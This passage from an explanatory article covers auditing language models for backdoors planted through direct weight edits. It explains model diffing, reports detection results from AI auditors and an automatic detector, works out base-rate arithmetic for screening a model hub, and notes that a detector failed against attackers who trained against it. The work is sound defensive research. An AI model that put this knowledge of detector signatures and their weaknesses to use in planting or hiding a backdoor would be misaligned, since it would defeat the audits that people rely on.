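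These experiments used openly harmful examples and tested ordinary harmful requests, so they do not show whether the penalty would stop a backdoor. A penalty is also weaker than a limit, because training can still make the penalized change if the task rewards it enough. The penalty applies only to the developer's own training run, so it does not restrain someone who edits a model directly.

### What a planted edit looks like

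A developer who receives a finished model can still examine what changed, which researchers call model diffing. Anthropic compares it to the diff tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading a million. The analogy is imperfect because fine-tuning may change billions of weights. An auditor cannot read a changed weight like a line of code, and so has to look for patterns across the changes.

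One such pattern arises because a direct edit is concentrated in a few neurons. In the earlier comparison, two updates had equal norm, but one moved all 8 billion weights by 0.0001 and the other moved the weights of seven neurons by 0.03. When each neuron's weight vectors are measured separately, a vector with 4,096 entries changes by 0.0001 × √4,096 = 0.0064 in the broad update and by 0.03 × √4,096 = 1.92 in the edited neurons, which is 300 times as much.

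This comparison needs a trustworthy copy of the original, which an auditor may not have. Zeng and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect their Lazarus edits from the edited model alone. They collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited every model in a fresh session of up to two hours. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

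| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but it never classified a model as clean, so it is hard to conclude anything when it flags nothing. Opus gave a verdict nearly every time, but it classified 47 of the 114 edited models as clean.

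Zeng and colleagues then turned the agents' methods into an automatic detector that uses five measurements. Two are based on how the agents recognized edits and identify neurons whose weight vectors are unusually long or short for their layer. The other three are based on the mathematics of the attack and test for features that the construction tends to leave behind. The agents' measurements alone caught 91.4% of edited models but also flagged 32.3% of clean ones. The mathematical measurements caught 80.0% of edited models and flagged 9.7% of clean ones. All five together caught 91.4% with a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

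Those percentages mean the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The edited models were also very similar, since all 114 came from three originals and two kinds of trigger. Because the researchers assigned each model to training or testing individually, the detector had probably been trained on near-copies of most of the edits it was tested on.

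Dabholkar and colleagues gave the auditor of their TrojanMaxxing backdoors a harder task, letting it read the weights but not run the model. It flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. It found unusually large norms, signals routed through otherwise dormant channels, and weights aligned with the attacker's target words, such as "Safe". When it found weights that were large for harmless reasons, it checked whether they were part of the model's normal design.

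The experiments produced only seven backdoored models, from five originals. Detecting all seven is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. The absence of false positives is also limited evidence: if five clean models were tested, for example, it would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 45%. The agents that planted the backdoors were told to make the trigger work and preserve normal performance, not to hide the edit from an auditor.

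### What an alarm means on a model hub

A false-positive rate of 9.7% is too high for screening a large collection in which backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub hosts 100,000 models and one in 1,000 contains a backdoor of the kind the detector recognizes, so that 100 models are backdoored and 99,900 are clean. The table shows the expected results at the rates Zeng and colleagues measured.

| Check | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
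|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 91 | 9,668 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 970 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 1,940 | 2.8% |

The automatic detector flags about 106 clean models for every backdoored one. A hub that removed every flagged model would lose nearly a tenth of its collection. A pass is more informative than an alarm, since only 9 of the roughly 90,000 models that pass have a backdoor, or about one in 10,500. Screening would therefore cut a user's risk of downloading a backdoored model at random about tenfold.

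The hub could run the detector first and send only the flagged models to an AI auditor. If the two made independent mistakes, Astra would leave about 67 backdoored and 94 clean models flagged, so 41% of the remaining flags would be correct. But both methods look for unusual weights, so both might well flag a harmless model whose weights are unusual. The hub would also need nearly 10,000 audit sessions of up to two hours each.

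Setting a stricter threshold for flagging models might help more. The detector ranked a random edited model above a random clean one 98% of the time, which suggests that a stricter threshold could remove many false alarms without missing many edits. Proving this would take many more clean models, because even a detector that flagged none of the 31 in the test could still wrongly flag 9% of clean models in general.

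The assumed rate of one in 1,000 may be far too high. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not yet seen the technique in real use. If only one of the 100,000 models had such a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

The same detector is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect tampering. Suppose a company discovers that an intruder had access to its weights and puts the chance of tampering at 10%. An alarm would raise that estimate to about 51%, and a pass would lower it to about 1%.

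### Finding the behavior instead of the edit

The detectors described so far show that someone has changed a model, but not what the change does. Shone and Dunlap (2026) try to find the trained-in behavior itself by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, is a November 2026 project from Anthropic's fellowship program.

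The approach relies on a neuron's key and value being fairly easy to interpret. An auditor can look at the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and at the words it makes more likely. For a neuron that carries a backdoor, the passages would point to the trigger and the words to the response.

Shone and Dunlap applied this to models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors or emergent misalignment. They also applied it to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviors and built auditing methods that find such behaviors from the weights. Their results suggest that fine-tuning largely reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. If so, an auditor could use a neuron's meaning in the original model as a guide to its role in the altered one.

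They also examined unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the methods that generalized best seemed to work through mechanisms resembling a backdoor. An audit that searches for such mechanisms could therefore flag a change that developers made for safety.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after such training and found that the differences on the first few words of random text were enough to reveal what the training was about. An auditor using this method would not have to guess the trigger. But the method works only if the training shifted the model's activations on ordinary text, and a Lazarus neuron is almost inactive on such text, so it is better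 to look for that kind of edit in the weights.

Researchers developed and tested all these audits on backdoors they already knew about. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their detector only on their own family of edits. A method tuned to the traces of one kind of edit may miss another kind entirely. Khilar's method, for example, failed against attackers who had trained against it. The detection rates above don't measure how often such failures would happen.

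Comparing a model with its original also requires having the right original. Zeng and colleagues recommend that developers sign their models cryptographically and include a record of the earlier versions and fine-tuning steps that produced each one. Anyone who downloads a model can then check who signed it and whether the weights have changed since. A signature cannot show that the weights were safe when the developer signed them, and the recipient still has to check that nobody alters the model after it is downloaded.
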